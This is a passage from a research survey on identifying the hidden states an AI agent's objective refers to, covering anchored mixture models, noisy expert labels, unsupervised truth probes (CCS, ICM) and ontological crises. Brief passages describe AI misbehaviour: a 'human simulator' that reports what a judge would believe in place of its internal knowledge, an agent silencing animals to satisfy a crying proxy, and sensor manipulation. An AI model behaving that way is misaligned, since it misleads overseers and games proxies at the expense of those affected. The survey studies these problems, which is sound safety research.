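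DSReg estimates the derivatives by fitting small regressions around sample points. It minimizes the sum of the derivatives' absolute values because the number of nonzero derivatives is hard to optimize directly. It needs no labels and can use a pretrained encoder. The table shows the average correlation between each true factor and the learned coordinate that best matches it, with no coordinate matched twice.

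| Images | LeJEPA alone | With DSReg |
|---|---|---|
| Eight factors that set the brightness of separate parts | 0.625 | 0.958 |
| Eight objects that each move along a lane | 0.591 | 0.961 |
| 3DShapes, a standard set of rendered objects | 0.640 | 0.921 |

The rotation adds no information, so a linear function of all the coordinates predicts the factors exactly as well as before. It helps when someone can use only one coordinate. The best single coordinate, chosen and scaled using a handful of labeled examples, explained 88% of a factor's variance in the first set of images and 90% in the second. Without DSReg, it predicted worse than a constant. On a harder set of images, where LeJEPA had recovered the state poorly, the average correlation was only about 0.60 even with DSReg. All the tests used simulated or rendered data, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a physical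 robot.

A creature's pain and fear might have identical footprints, since both might change heart rate, movement and cries, and DSReg couldn't then separate them. Even if it can, d coordinates still have 2^d · d! possible combinations of order and sign, which is more than ten million for eight coordinates. A person can look at the image to see which coordinate moves the cup and in which direction. The footprint of pain may help identify its coordinate, but someone still has to know whether a higher value means more pain or less.

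### A preference for simple explanations

Neural networks tend to favour simple functions, and this tendency can also select among equivalent models. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang and colleagues represent each latent variable as 1 or −1. Any function of these variables can be written as a weighted sum of their products, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product. They study a network that minimizes the combined degree of the functions that compute its representation and the functions that turn the representation into an answer for each task.

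Suppose one variable records whether a creature is in pain and another whether it is hungry, with 1 for yes and −1 for no. A second representation keeps the pain variable but replaces hunger with the product of the two, which is 1 when the creature is both in pain and hungry, or neither. Each representation can be computed from the other, but they make different tasks easy.

| Task | Degree using pain and hunger | Degree using pain and the product |
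|---|---|---|
| Predict pain | 1 | 1 |
| Predict hunger | 1 | 2 |
| Predict whether it has both or neither | 2 | 1 |

If the network has to predict hunger more often than "both or neither", the first representation gives lower total complexity. For a single task, Zhang and colleagues prove that learning a separate representation never lowers the total complexity. With many tasks drawn uniformly from all possible ones, every representation that preserves the information gives the same average complexity. But if low-degree functions of the true latent variables are even slightly more likely to be chosen as tasks, the representation that gives the lowest complexity with unlimited tasks recovers those variables up to order and negation.

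This assumes that most real-world tasks are simple in terms of the variables someone cares about. The proof also requires some tasks of degree 1, in which the latent variables themselves are outputs. These tasks can be extremely rare, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that they are often unnecessary. A network trained to predict a farm's milk yield and feed costs may rarely face a task that is simplest in terms of suffering, in which case nothing in its training favors representing suffering as a separate variable.

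What counts as simple also depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues prove that under an unsuitable measure of degree, the lowest-degree representation can mix the true variables in complicated ways. Their experiments show how architecture matters in a different setting. Standard networks built from straight-line pieces fitted polynomials well within the training range but badly outside it. Replacing half of these pieces with functions such as x and x² greatly improved predictions outside the range.

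### Recovering only what the objective needs

Many objectives depend on only a few latent variables. A designer who cares about an animal's pain and temperature doesn't need to know how the model represents the lighting. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines when a model can separate the latent variables relevant to a task from the rest.

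In their setting, latent states influence actions, which in turn contribute to tasks, and records show which tasks were being carried out. They compare the true model with any observationally equivalent one and count how many latent variables each task depends on. If these dependencies vary enough across states, an equivalent model can't have fewer of them than the true model, but it may have more. If training also keeps their number down to the true one, the learned variables for a task are an invertible function of the true relevant variables alone:

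ŝ_rel = h(s_rel).

The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and doesn't require the latent variables to have different footprints. In simulations where a fifth of the latent variables were relevant, the learned part contained most of the information about those variables and little about the others. In generated pictures of cats, a model trained with the sparsity penalty could add glasses while leaving other features mostly unchanged. Without the penalty, adding glasses also changed features such as colour.

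This could help in the earlier example, where the goal is a photograph of a comfortable animal, because a planner that measured distance only in the relevant variables would ignore the animal's position and the lighting. But h can still distort or mix the relevant variables. If pain and temperature are both relevant, a learned coordinate may combine them in any way, so a formula that trades one off against the other has no fixed meaning. If only pain is relevant, the learned coordinate must either always rise or always fall as pain increases, but we don't know which, or how much pain a given change in the coordinate represents.

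The constraint also depends on whose tasks the records describe. If keepers respond to restlessness because they take it for pain, the variable relevant to their actions is restlessness. A model that had recovered the task-relevant part perfectly would then classify a quiet animal in severe pain as fine.

### How happy is the average person?

Economists have argued at length about happiness, a hidden quantity whose spacing is unknown. The US General Social Survey asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". The standard model gives each person a hidden level of happiness h and uses two cutoffs to divide it into the three answers. If we replace h with any increasing function of h and change the cutoffs to match, everyone's answer stays the same.

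Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, ask when such answers can show which of two groups is happier on average. Without assumptions about the distribution of happiness, group A ranks above group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. Bond and Lang (2018) re-examine nine well-known findings in an empirical appendix, and none meets these conditions.

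Researchers therefore usually assume that happiness follows a normal distribution within each group. For example, suppose that under policy A, 12% of people are not too happy, 67% are pretty happy and 21% are very happy. Under policy B, the shares are 31%, 38% and 31%. If the cutoffs are 0 and 1, the normal model gives A a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and B a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the averages on two other scales.

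| Scale | Average under A | Average under B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| e^h | 2.06 | 2.72 | B |
| −e^(−h) | −0.62 | −1.00 | A |

All three scales fit the survey equally well. On the scale e^(ch), with c > 0, a group's average is exp(cμ + c²σ²/2), where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation under the normal model. The ranking therefore reverses at

c = 2(μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_B² − σ_A²),

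which is about 0.27 here. If the formula gives a negative c, the scale −e^(−|c|h) reverses the ranking instead. Some scale of this kind always works unless the two standard deviations are exactly equal, and no test can establish exact equality.

The appendix applies this to the Easterlin paradox, the finding that Americans did not become happier on average as the country grew richer. Under the normal model, a rise in national income goes with slightly lower average happiness and a smaller spread. A scale with c = −0.68 removes the negative relation, and more strongly skewed scales make it positive, but the positive relation becomes statistically significant at the 5% level only at c = −2.25. Bond and Lang show that whether the data support the paradox depends on the scale, but they don't show that growth made people happier.

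Different groups may also use the answers differently. When a survey offers three answers, the data can't distinguish between men being happier than women and men having a lower standard for calling themselves happy. With at least four answers, one can test whether groups use the same standards, assuming happiness is normally or log-normally distributed. Bond and Lang rejected that hypothesis in every case they tested.

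### Replies and response times

The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* describes Bond and Lang's paper as a recent example of an old scepticism about measuring feelings, which once led economists to largely give up trying. Defenders of happiness research can reply that a scale may fit the answers and still be implausible. Bond and Lang accept that some findings take much more skew to reverse than others. They use the US income distribution, where the mean is at the 74th percentile, as a reference point. In the example above, e^h puts B's mean at only the 69th percentile, so the reversal doesn't require an extreme distribution. But skew in income is weak evidence that happiness is skewed too.

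Another response is to compare medians, since an increasing change of scale never alters which of two medians is higher. In the example, A has the higher median on all three scales. The comparison still relies on the normal model, because both medians fall within "pretty happy" and the shares alone don't show which is higher. The median also ignores how badly off the unhappiest people are. It stays the same if a policy makes the most miserable tenth of the population much worse off, so it is a poor measure for someone whose main concern is suffering.

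More data can help if they contain information about intensity. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, propose recording how long people take to answer, since people far above the cutoff for "happy" should answer faster than people close to it. In an online survey, they asked some people a follow-up question about how happy or unhappy they were. Those who chose the extreme follow-up answer had answered the original question faster, by three to five times the standard error. But this choice explained only about 0.5% of the variation in response times, so one person's response time is weak evidence of their happiness.

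Response times can settle a ranking. Suppose a survey offers only "happy" and "unhappy", and people answer faster the further their happiness is from the cutoff, with the same relationship between distance and time in both groups. For any time limit, the share of a group that answers "happy" within the limit is then the share whose happiness exceeds some level. If group A has a larger share of "happy" answers and a smaller share of "unhappy" answers than group B within every time limit, then a larger share of A is above every level of happiness, so A's average is higher on every increasing scale.

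Policies A and B from the earlier example would fail this test because B has more people at both extremes. Response times would show that the ranking depends on the scale, and someone would still have to decide how much a gain for a miserable person matters compared with a gain for a happy one. A designer can make that value judgment openly instead of letting it follow from the assumption of a normal distribution.

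Liu and Netzer also use response times to test the usual distributional assumptions. They reject the assumptions in some cases but find the evidence broadly consistent with the conclusions of conventional models. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) work out more generally which properties of a hidden variable response times can reveal, and use the result to test whether extra income adds less happiness as people get richer.

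The method assumes that groups read at the same speed, so if one group reads more slowly, its members may seem less certain of their answers than they are. Response times measure distance from a person's own cutoff, so they can't show whether two people who quickly answer "happy" have the same standard for happiness.

### A stable label for the wrong state

Suppose a designer wants a creature to be comfortable and assumes that comfortable animals lie still, but this species lies still when it is in pain. The designer orders the states by average movement and gives utility 1 to state 1, the stiller one. The agent then uses a treatment that looks like a clear improvement because it raises the share of the still state from 0.3 to 0.6, but the creature's share of time in comfort falls from 0.7 to 0.4.

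The ordering constraint gives the name "state 1" to the same real condition of the creature in every fit, but the designer valued a different condition. Every fit therefore implies that the creature should be treated, and a larger data set only makes the estimates more precise. Without the constraint, repeated fits would have given conflicting results about the treatment, which would have alerted the designer to the ambiguity.

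More sophisticated constraints can fail in the same way. DSReg might isolate a coordinate for muscle tension that the designer mistakes for pain, and a preference for simplicity might select whatever best predicts the training tasks. These methods choose among models using means, footprints or degrees, none of which measures what the designer cares about. A constraint makes a label refer to the valued state only if the designer is right about that state's observable effects, for example that animals of this species move less when they are in pain.

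## Anchoring observations, and deciding without enough of them

A designer can refer to a state without describing it. Suppose a vet examines the creature when the sensor reads −2 and finds it comfortable. The designer can then give utility 1 to whichever state the creature was in during that check. The vet's finding is an anchor, because it fixes the latent state of one observation from outside the model. Swapping the names of the states moves the anchored reading from state 1 to state 2 and the utility with it, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An anchor requires only that the vet be right about one animal at one time, whereas an ordering rule requires the designer to know how comfort generally shows itself.

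### How many anchors a model needs

If all K! ways of naming the hidden states are equally likely, identifying the correct one takes log₂(K!) bits of information, which is 1 bit for two states and about 6.9 bits for five. If each anchored reading clearly comes from one state, the first anchor in a five-state model supplies log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, because it shows which of the five states has a given name. Anchors in three other states supply 2, about 1.6 and 1 bits, and the last state gets the remaining name. K − 1 anchors are therefore enough if they come from different states.

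An objective may not require naming every state. If one of the five states has utility 1 and the others have utility 0, a single anchor in the valued state determines the objective. Three-way choices and response times also add information about the strength of people's preferences and feelings, but they don't connect a name with a condition as an anchor does.

Anchors can also undo a rotation. Suppose a model has learned Uz instead of the true state z, where U is an unknown orthogonal matrix. Someone who measures the true state on one occasion learns where U sends that vector. With d coordinates, d anchors whose states are linearly independent determine U completely, and d − 1 determine it except for one possible reflection. If the state is a creature's body temperature and blood sugar, measuring both on two occasions would usually be enough, apart from measurement error.

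### Anchored mixtures

In *Anchored Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Models*, Kunkel and Peruggia (2018) build anchors into the model by assigning a few observations to particular components with probability 1. They infer the rest as usual. They prove that each grouping of the data that the anchors allow has a single labelling if and only if at least K − 1 of the K components contain an anchor.

This still leaves some doubt about which component is which. As the data grow, the posterior probability of each naming approaches a limit, which is proportional to the density that the anchored readings have under that naming. Suppose the designer anchors a single reading x of the creature to state 1. The limiting probability that state 1 is the low-reading condition is

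1/(1 + e^(4x)).

Kunkel and Peruggia call the probability of the most likely naming α, and recommend reporting it as a measure of how good the anchors are. Here α is 0.9997 when the anchored reading is −2, 0.88 when it is −0.5, and 0.5 when it is 0. Further unanchored readings don't raise it.

One way to choose anchors is anchored EM, which adds a step to the usual algorithm. After computing how probable each component is for each observation, it anchors the observations that most clearly belong to each component, then refits the parameters. Another method picks the anchors that minimize the entropy of the limiting distribution over namings. With K components, this entropy is log₂(K!) bits without anchors and would be 0 if one naming were certain. For two components with equal variances, the best anchors are the lowest and highest readings.

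Kunkel and Peruggia fitted five components, with one anchor each, to a standard data set of galaxy velocities. Anchored EM took 10.5 seconds to choose the anchors and gave an estimated α of 0.9982. Minimum entropy took 13.8 seconds and gave 0.9994. Stephens's relabelling method took 658 seconds. It also gave two neighbouring components almost the same average velocity, 20.1 and 19.9, whereas anchored EM gave 17.3 and 19.8. But the anchor for the lower component was a galaxy at 16.1, which probably pulled that estimate down. Kunkel and Peruggia say it is hard to tell whether components that overlap this much should be clearly separated.

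Both methods choose anchors from the readings alone, so they stabilize the names without connecting them to anything a designer values. In another of the paper's examples, a volunteer wearing an accelerometer simulated falls and performed everyday activities such as sitting down, in 150 trials altogether. The researchers fitted five components with two anchors each. They knew what the volunteer had done in each trial, so they could connect the components to those activities and say that only 2% of the trials in one component were falls and that another contained none. A designer could let the algorithm find the most informative readings, then ask a vet to examine the creature when the sensor next gives one.

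Kunkel and Peruggia advise using as few anchors as the uniqueness condition allows, because too many anchors worsened predictions in their simulations when the components overlapped. Kunkel and Peruggia (2019) point out in *Statistical inference with anchored Bayesian mixture of regressions models* that mistaken anchors can also be harmful. The model can't correct such a mistake, since it gives probability zero to every grouping that contradicts an anchor.

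### Labels that are sometimes wrong

A vet who judges a hidden state is usually inferring it too, so using the judgment as evidence is safer than assuming it is correct. If q is again the probability that the low-reading condition is the one the designer values, treating is worth 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) and not treating is worth 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q).

Suppose q starts at 0.5. A vet who is right 90% of the time in either condition examines the creature when its reading clearly places it in the low-reading condition, and says it is comfortable. By Bayes' rule, q rises to 0.9. Treatment is then worth 0.58, against 0.34 without it.

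An agent that took the label as certain would calculate 0.6 and 0.3 instead. It would still treat, but it would also treat in some cases where the cost is too high. If treatment costs 0.27, the agent's calculated advantage of 0.30 seems to justify it, but the correct advantage of 0.24 does not.

Each further independent label of this quality multiplies the odds by 9 if it agrees and divides them by 9 if it disagrees. Three agreeing labels give odds of 729 to 1, so q is about 0.999. If labels were right only 60% of the time, the same confidence would require 17 agreeing labels.

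Shared errors weaken this considerably. Suppose the vets all learned to recognize comfort from the same textbook, and there is a 5% chance that the textbook has the signs backwards. Each vet also makes occasional independent mistakes, so a single label is 90% accurate overall. Three agreeing labels then raise q only to about 0.95, and more labels from vets who learned from that textbook cannot raise it above 0.95.

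The 90% figure also needs to be justified. If three vets judge the same animals and make independent errors, the pattern of their agreement determines each vet's accuracy, as it did for the three alarms, but only up to swapping the labels of the two conditions. Three vets who are right 90% of the time produce the same records as three who are wrong 90% of the time, if the shares of the two conditions are also swapped. The anchoring therefore comes from the assumption that vets do better than chance, and their agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

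### Anchors that fit more than one state

Perfectly accurate labels can still be ambiguous. If every animal that the vets labelled as suffering was crying, and every animal they labelled as comfortable was quiet, the labels fit "suffering" and "crying" equally well. An agent that interprets them as "crying" can reach its goal by silencing the animals. More labels of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity, but one correctly labelled animal that suffers in silence would.

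Such a case is harder to find when the valued state coincides with the labeller's beliefs. AI safety researchers study this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to reveal what it internally represents about the world. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarizes the standard distinction between a "direct translator", which reports those representations faithfully, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. If the AI's representations are accurate, the two give the same answer whenever the judge is right. Anchors therefore can't separate them in cases that people judge correctly, and favour the human simulator in cases that people misjudge.

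### Looking for truth without labels

One response is to do without human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried this with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding a representation of truth inside a language model. CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". A probe, which is a simple function of the numbers the language model computes internally, gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. For each question, training minimizes

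[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the other term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

A probe that assigns 0.95 to a statement and 0.05 to its negation has a loss of 0.0025, and so does a probe that swaps the two values. Consistency doesn't determine which statement is true, because exchanging true and false throughout still leaves a statement and its negation with opposite values. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), a later reworking of the method, requires a direction **n** that gives the two statements in each pair opposite signs, and −**n** meets this condition whenever **n** does.

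CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the language models directly (with an adjustment for bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained on true labels. But Burns and colleagues scored CCS under both signs and counted the better result, so they used the true labels to get the missing bit, the choice of sign.

They also suggest a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B in opposite groups, exactly one of them is true, so "A and B" must be false. The group it falls into is therefore the false one. However, exchanging true and false also exchanges the logical roles of "and" and "or". The method works only if the word "and" already has its usual meaning, so it still relies on an anchor.

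Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, also proved that the loss doesn't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. For any rule h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the loss zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0. There are 2^N such rules for N questions. Fixing the sign with one labelled question excludes half of them and leaves N − 1 bits undetermined.

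The theorem doesn't imply that training will find an arbitrary rule, or that a simple probe can express one. The learned rule depends on which features are prominent, and in experiments it often tracked something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Many CCS probes then detected which word was present with perfect accuracy, while their accuracy at detecting whether the review was positive fell to chance.

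In another of their experiments, all the anchors came from cases where the truth coincided with something else. The prompt describes a character called Alice, who classifies texts by topic and answers correctly except when the topic is a company, where she always answers wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. The researchers fixed each probe's sign using only texts on other topics, where Alice is right. CCS performed well on those topics. On texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave Alice's answers, although the probes differed only in their random starting values. Two simpler unsupervised methods were less affected. The labels used to fix the signs were all correct, but they couldn't show whether a probe followed the truth or Alice.

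### Unsupervised elicitation since 2025

Newer methods perform much better than CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which uses a language model trained only to predict text. ICM searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others, and it penalizes contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same problem as true. The table shows the resulting models' accuracy in percent.

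| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on external labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (true labels) |
| Recognizing common misconceptions | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (true labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowdsourced labels) |

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

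ICM can also find the sign. It starts from a few random labels, and when the researchers made all of these wrong, accuracy fell only moderately. The information about which label means "true" must therefore come mainly from the language model, which learned from human writing how people use the word. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theory of such methods, likewise describes the search as unsupervised but the full training pipeline as semi-supervised.

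Human writing supplies anchors only for concepts that people write about, and a method like ICM also has to pick the right concept. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the language model or the task pointed to that preference.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods, including one related to ICM that needs less compute, on harder data and found none of them reliable. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions at random, most methods lost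 more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most also assigned about as much confidence to answers about political value judgments as to answers about mathematics.

Labels from easier tasks helped in some cases. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled comparisons of numbers, then used it to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones. With the larger of two language models, it ranked a random safe example above a random malicious one 87% of the time. No other method exceeded 75% when nearly all of its training examples were safe. But with the smaller model, the probe's figure was only 67%, and combining easy labels with unsupervised training didn't solve the problems in general. The researchers warn that where nobody has true labels, such failures can go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

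People write a lot about suffering, so these methods might learn what the word means without any labelled animals. But they might equally learn what people usually believe about animal suffering, which is wrong for a species that lies still when in pain. Telling which a method has learned would require anchors from cases where that belief is wrong.

### Acting while the naming is unknown

Sometimes an agent must act before anyone can provide an anchor. If it treats the creature with probability t, the agent's expected utility is 0.3 + 0.3t when the low-reading condition is the valued one, and 0.7 − 0.3t when the high-reading condition is. The table compares four rules for choosing t.

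| Rule | Probability of treating | Utility if low readings are good | Utility if high readings are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the namings with equal weights | Any | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.70 to 0.40 |
| Maximin | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Minimax regret | 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Act only where all namings agree | 0, if no treatment is the default | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Averaging gives 0.5 for every t, so the agent is again indifferent.

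Maximin makes the worst case as good as possible. Treating with probability 2/3 keeps the creature in each condition half of the time, which guarantees a utility of 0.5 under both namings because the result doesn't depend on which condition is good. If the creature spent half its time in each condition without treatment, a maximin agent would never treat it, even if treatment could make it comfortable almost all the time.

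Minimax regret compares each choice with the best one under the same naming. An agent that treats with probability t loses 0.3(1 − t) if low readings are good and 0.3t if high readings are good. The larger of these is smallest at t = 1/2, where both are 0.15. One objection to this rule is that options the agent doesn't use can affect its choice. Suppose a stronger treatment becomes available that would raise the share of the low-reading condition to 0.9. Always giving the original treatment now minimizes the largest regret, at 0.3 under either naming. The agent therefore switches from tossing a coin to always giving the original treatment, although it never uses the stronger one.

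The last rule departs from a default only when doing so is better under every equivalent model, as in Kasy's ranking of class-size policies. For the creature, no change in the shares is better under both namings, so the agent leaves the creature alone. The rule is more useful when the namings partly match. Suppose a vet has identified a third condition as severe suffering, with utility 0. The other two conditions have utilities 1 and 0.6, but nobody knows which is which. A medicine eliminates severe suffering, which had a share of 0.2, and adds 0.1 to each of the other shares. This raises utility by 0.16 under both namings, so the agent can give the medicine.

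*The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) gives a general test for when data determine the average difference in value between two decisions, even if they don't determine the mix of hidden classes. Let p list the unknown share of each hidden class, and let A be the known matrix of the probability of each observable response in each class, so the observed response shares are Ap. Let d list how much better one decision is than the other for each class. The average difference, dᵀp, is identifiable for every possible p if and only if d is a weighted sum of the rows of A.

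For example, suppose an alarm sounds for 90% of animals in severe pain, 50% of those in mild pain and 10% of those without pain. An alarm rate of 50% could mean that all the animals are in mild pain, or that half are in severe pain and half have none. A painkiller that brings relief of 1, 0.5 and 0 in the three classes has an average benefit of 0.5 either way. A sedative that brings relief of 1 to animals in severe pain and 0 to the rest has an average benefit of 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The agent can decide about the painkiller, but not about the sedative if the average benefit needed to justify it lies between 0 and 0.5. The test assumes that someone knows the alarm rate for each class, which usually requires labelled animals.

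Acting only where all namings agree is the most cautious rule if the default is tolerable and the agent can ask for help. But doing nothing leaves the creature suffering 70% of the time if low readings are good. All four rules have an average utility of 0.5 over the two namings, so none of them replaces an anchoring observation.

### What one more anchor is worth

Suppose both namings are equally likely at first, and the agent then chooses the better action with probability r. The better action is worth 0.6 under one naming and 0.7 under the other, an average of 0.65. The worse one is worth 0.3 or 0.4, an average of 0.35. The expected utility is therefore 0.65r + 0.35(1 − r).

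| Labels available before acting | Chance of choosing correctly | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| One, right 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.620 |
| Two, independent | 0.9 | 0.620 |
| Three, independent | 0.972 | 0.642 |
| Unlimited, with a 5% chance of a shared reversal | 0.95 | 0.635 |
| One that is certainly right | 1 | 0.650 |

One label that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.12, most of the 0.15 that a perfect anchor would provide. A second such label adds nothing by itself, because if it agrees with the first, the agent does what it would have done anyway, and if it disagrees, q returns to 0.5 and both actions are equally good. The second label becomes useful only together with a third, or if a cost of treatment changes the value of q at which the agent would switch actions. Three independent vets are also worth more than any number of vets who learned from the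 same doubtful textbook.

The other rules value a perfect anchor differently. For a maximin agent, it raises the guaranteed utility by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6. For an agent that minimizes regret, it removes a possible loss of 0.15. An agent that acts only where the namings agree gains 0.3 if low readings turn out to be good. If high readings turn out to be good, it gains nothing, because it was already leaving the creature alone.

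These gains recur as long as the anchor remains valid. If utility is the share of time the creature spends in comfort, a label that raises utility by 0.12 adds 44 days of comfort a year. If an examination took away a full day of comfort, the label would make up the loss within nine days.

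## Keeping the objective when the model changes

An anchor ties an objective to a latent state in one model, but the agent may later adopt a better model with different states. Matching old states to new ones is fairly easy when a refit has only changed their names or moved their means a little. It is harder when the new model has more states, divides the world differently, or has no state like the one the designer valued.

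### Mapping new states to old ones

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this situation an ontological crisis. Suppose a designer gives an agent that knows only classical physics the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The designer could instead define the utility over the agent's sensor readings, which a change of model doesn't affect. De Blanc objects that designers care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

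De Blanc's procedure applies to models with finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The procedure looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that does the reverse. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by the probabilities that φ assigns them for that new state.

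With good maps, either model can do the other's work. One should be able to translate a new state with φ, predict the effect of an action in the old model, translate the result back with ψ, and arrive close to the new model's own prediction. The predicted readings should also agree. De Blanc therefore minimizes

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where D is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between matching columns.

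In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten searches from random starting points, φ matched each end with the corresponding old end, the second cell with the old second cell, and the fourth with the old third. It mapped the middle cell to an almost even mixture of the old second and third cells. The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and all other cells have 0, as one would hope. If the goal had been the old third cell, the fourth cell would now have utility 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

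De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. By design, the maps also depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of the states. If the old model has a symmetry, its structure can't determine which state is which, and faster computers wouldn't fix this.

### Two mappings that fit equally well

Suppose an animal is always in one of two conditions. Treatment switches its condition, and without treatment its condition stays the same. In the old model, an alarm sounds on half of checks in either condition, and the designer gives utility 1 to state 1 and 0 to state 2. In a better model, the alarm sounds on 60% of checks in condition A and 40% in condition B. The table shows the two mappings with the lowest score.

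| Old state for A | Old state for B | Score | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | State 2 | 0.081 | 1 | 0 |
| State 2 | State 1 | 0.081 | 0 | 1 |

Both mappings reproduce the effects of treatment perfectly and are equally wrong about the alarm. When the animal is in condition A, the top-row mapping implies leaving it alone and the other implies treating it. A search from a random starting point will find one or the other by chance. Averaging them leaves the agent indifferent, as averaging over namings did.

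The same thing happens whenever exchanging some of the old states leaves all the old model's matrices unchanged. Applying the exchange to any pair of maps then gives another pair with exactly the same score. More data may improve the new model, but the two pairs will still score the same.

A record of how the old state got its meaning can break the tie between conditions A and B. Suppose state 1 was the condition in which a vet found the animal comfortable on Monday. Nobody treated the animal during the next 100 checks, and the alarm sounded on 60 of them. If A and B were equally likely on Monday, the odds in favour of A are now (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, so condition A should have utility 1. The designer can make this inference only if they kept the vet's finding and the later readings, since the old model's matrices contain neither.

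Kosoy also sees no reason why de Blanc's procedure should produce a reward that an experiment could estimate. In the example, an experiment could not estimate even the old utility, because the two old states are a single instrumental state. Kosoy would prefer to extend a reward from the old model to all possible instrumental states, perhaps by choosing the extension with the shortest description, but leaves the details open.

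### Variables that later models must contain

Some variables may be safer to value than others because any good model has to represent them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to everything they might observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Their latent variables may be completely different, but each agent's latent must account for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. When a single agent changes its model, Alice is the agent before the change and Bob is the agent after it.

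The answer is that Alice's latent Λ must be natural, which requires two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. If two chunks of the gas are some distance apart, the detailed state of either one gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the motion of the molecules in one chunk provides almost no information about the motion in the other. Temperature is therefore a natural latent, at least approximately.

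A natural latent translates because Alice can calculate it from either X₁ or X₂ and always get the same result. Fixing the value of Bob's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent, and two independent quantities can always agree only if both are constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's. Conversely, if Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. Fixing X₁ also makes X₁ and X₂ independent. By the same reasoning, Alice's latent must be a function of X₂.

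De Blanc's agent could therefore keep valuing temperature after it adopts quantum physics. The new theory only has to make the same predictions about the two chunks and explain how they are related, and it can do this without mentioning atoms.

The creature with mean readings of −2 and 2 also passes the test if it stays in one condition all day. Let X₁ be ten readings from the morning and X₂ ten from the afternoon. Either set identifies the condition with an error probability below one in a billion, and the condition explains why the two sets are similar. A later model might split the high-reading condition in two or use different variables, but if it predicts the readings equally well and explains the similarity, its latents will determine the condition. The symmetry in the previous example is not a problem here, because Alice's rule for calculating her latent from the readings also determines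 which value stands for which condition.

The valued variable doesn't have to mediate between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that does mediate between them determines every variable that is redundant between them. For example, if the weather also affects the readings in both halves of the day, the creature's condition no longer explains everything the two sets of readings have in common. But any model's latent that explains all of it must still determine the condition.

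### Approximate translation

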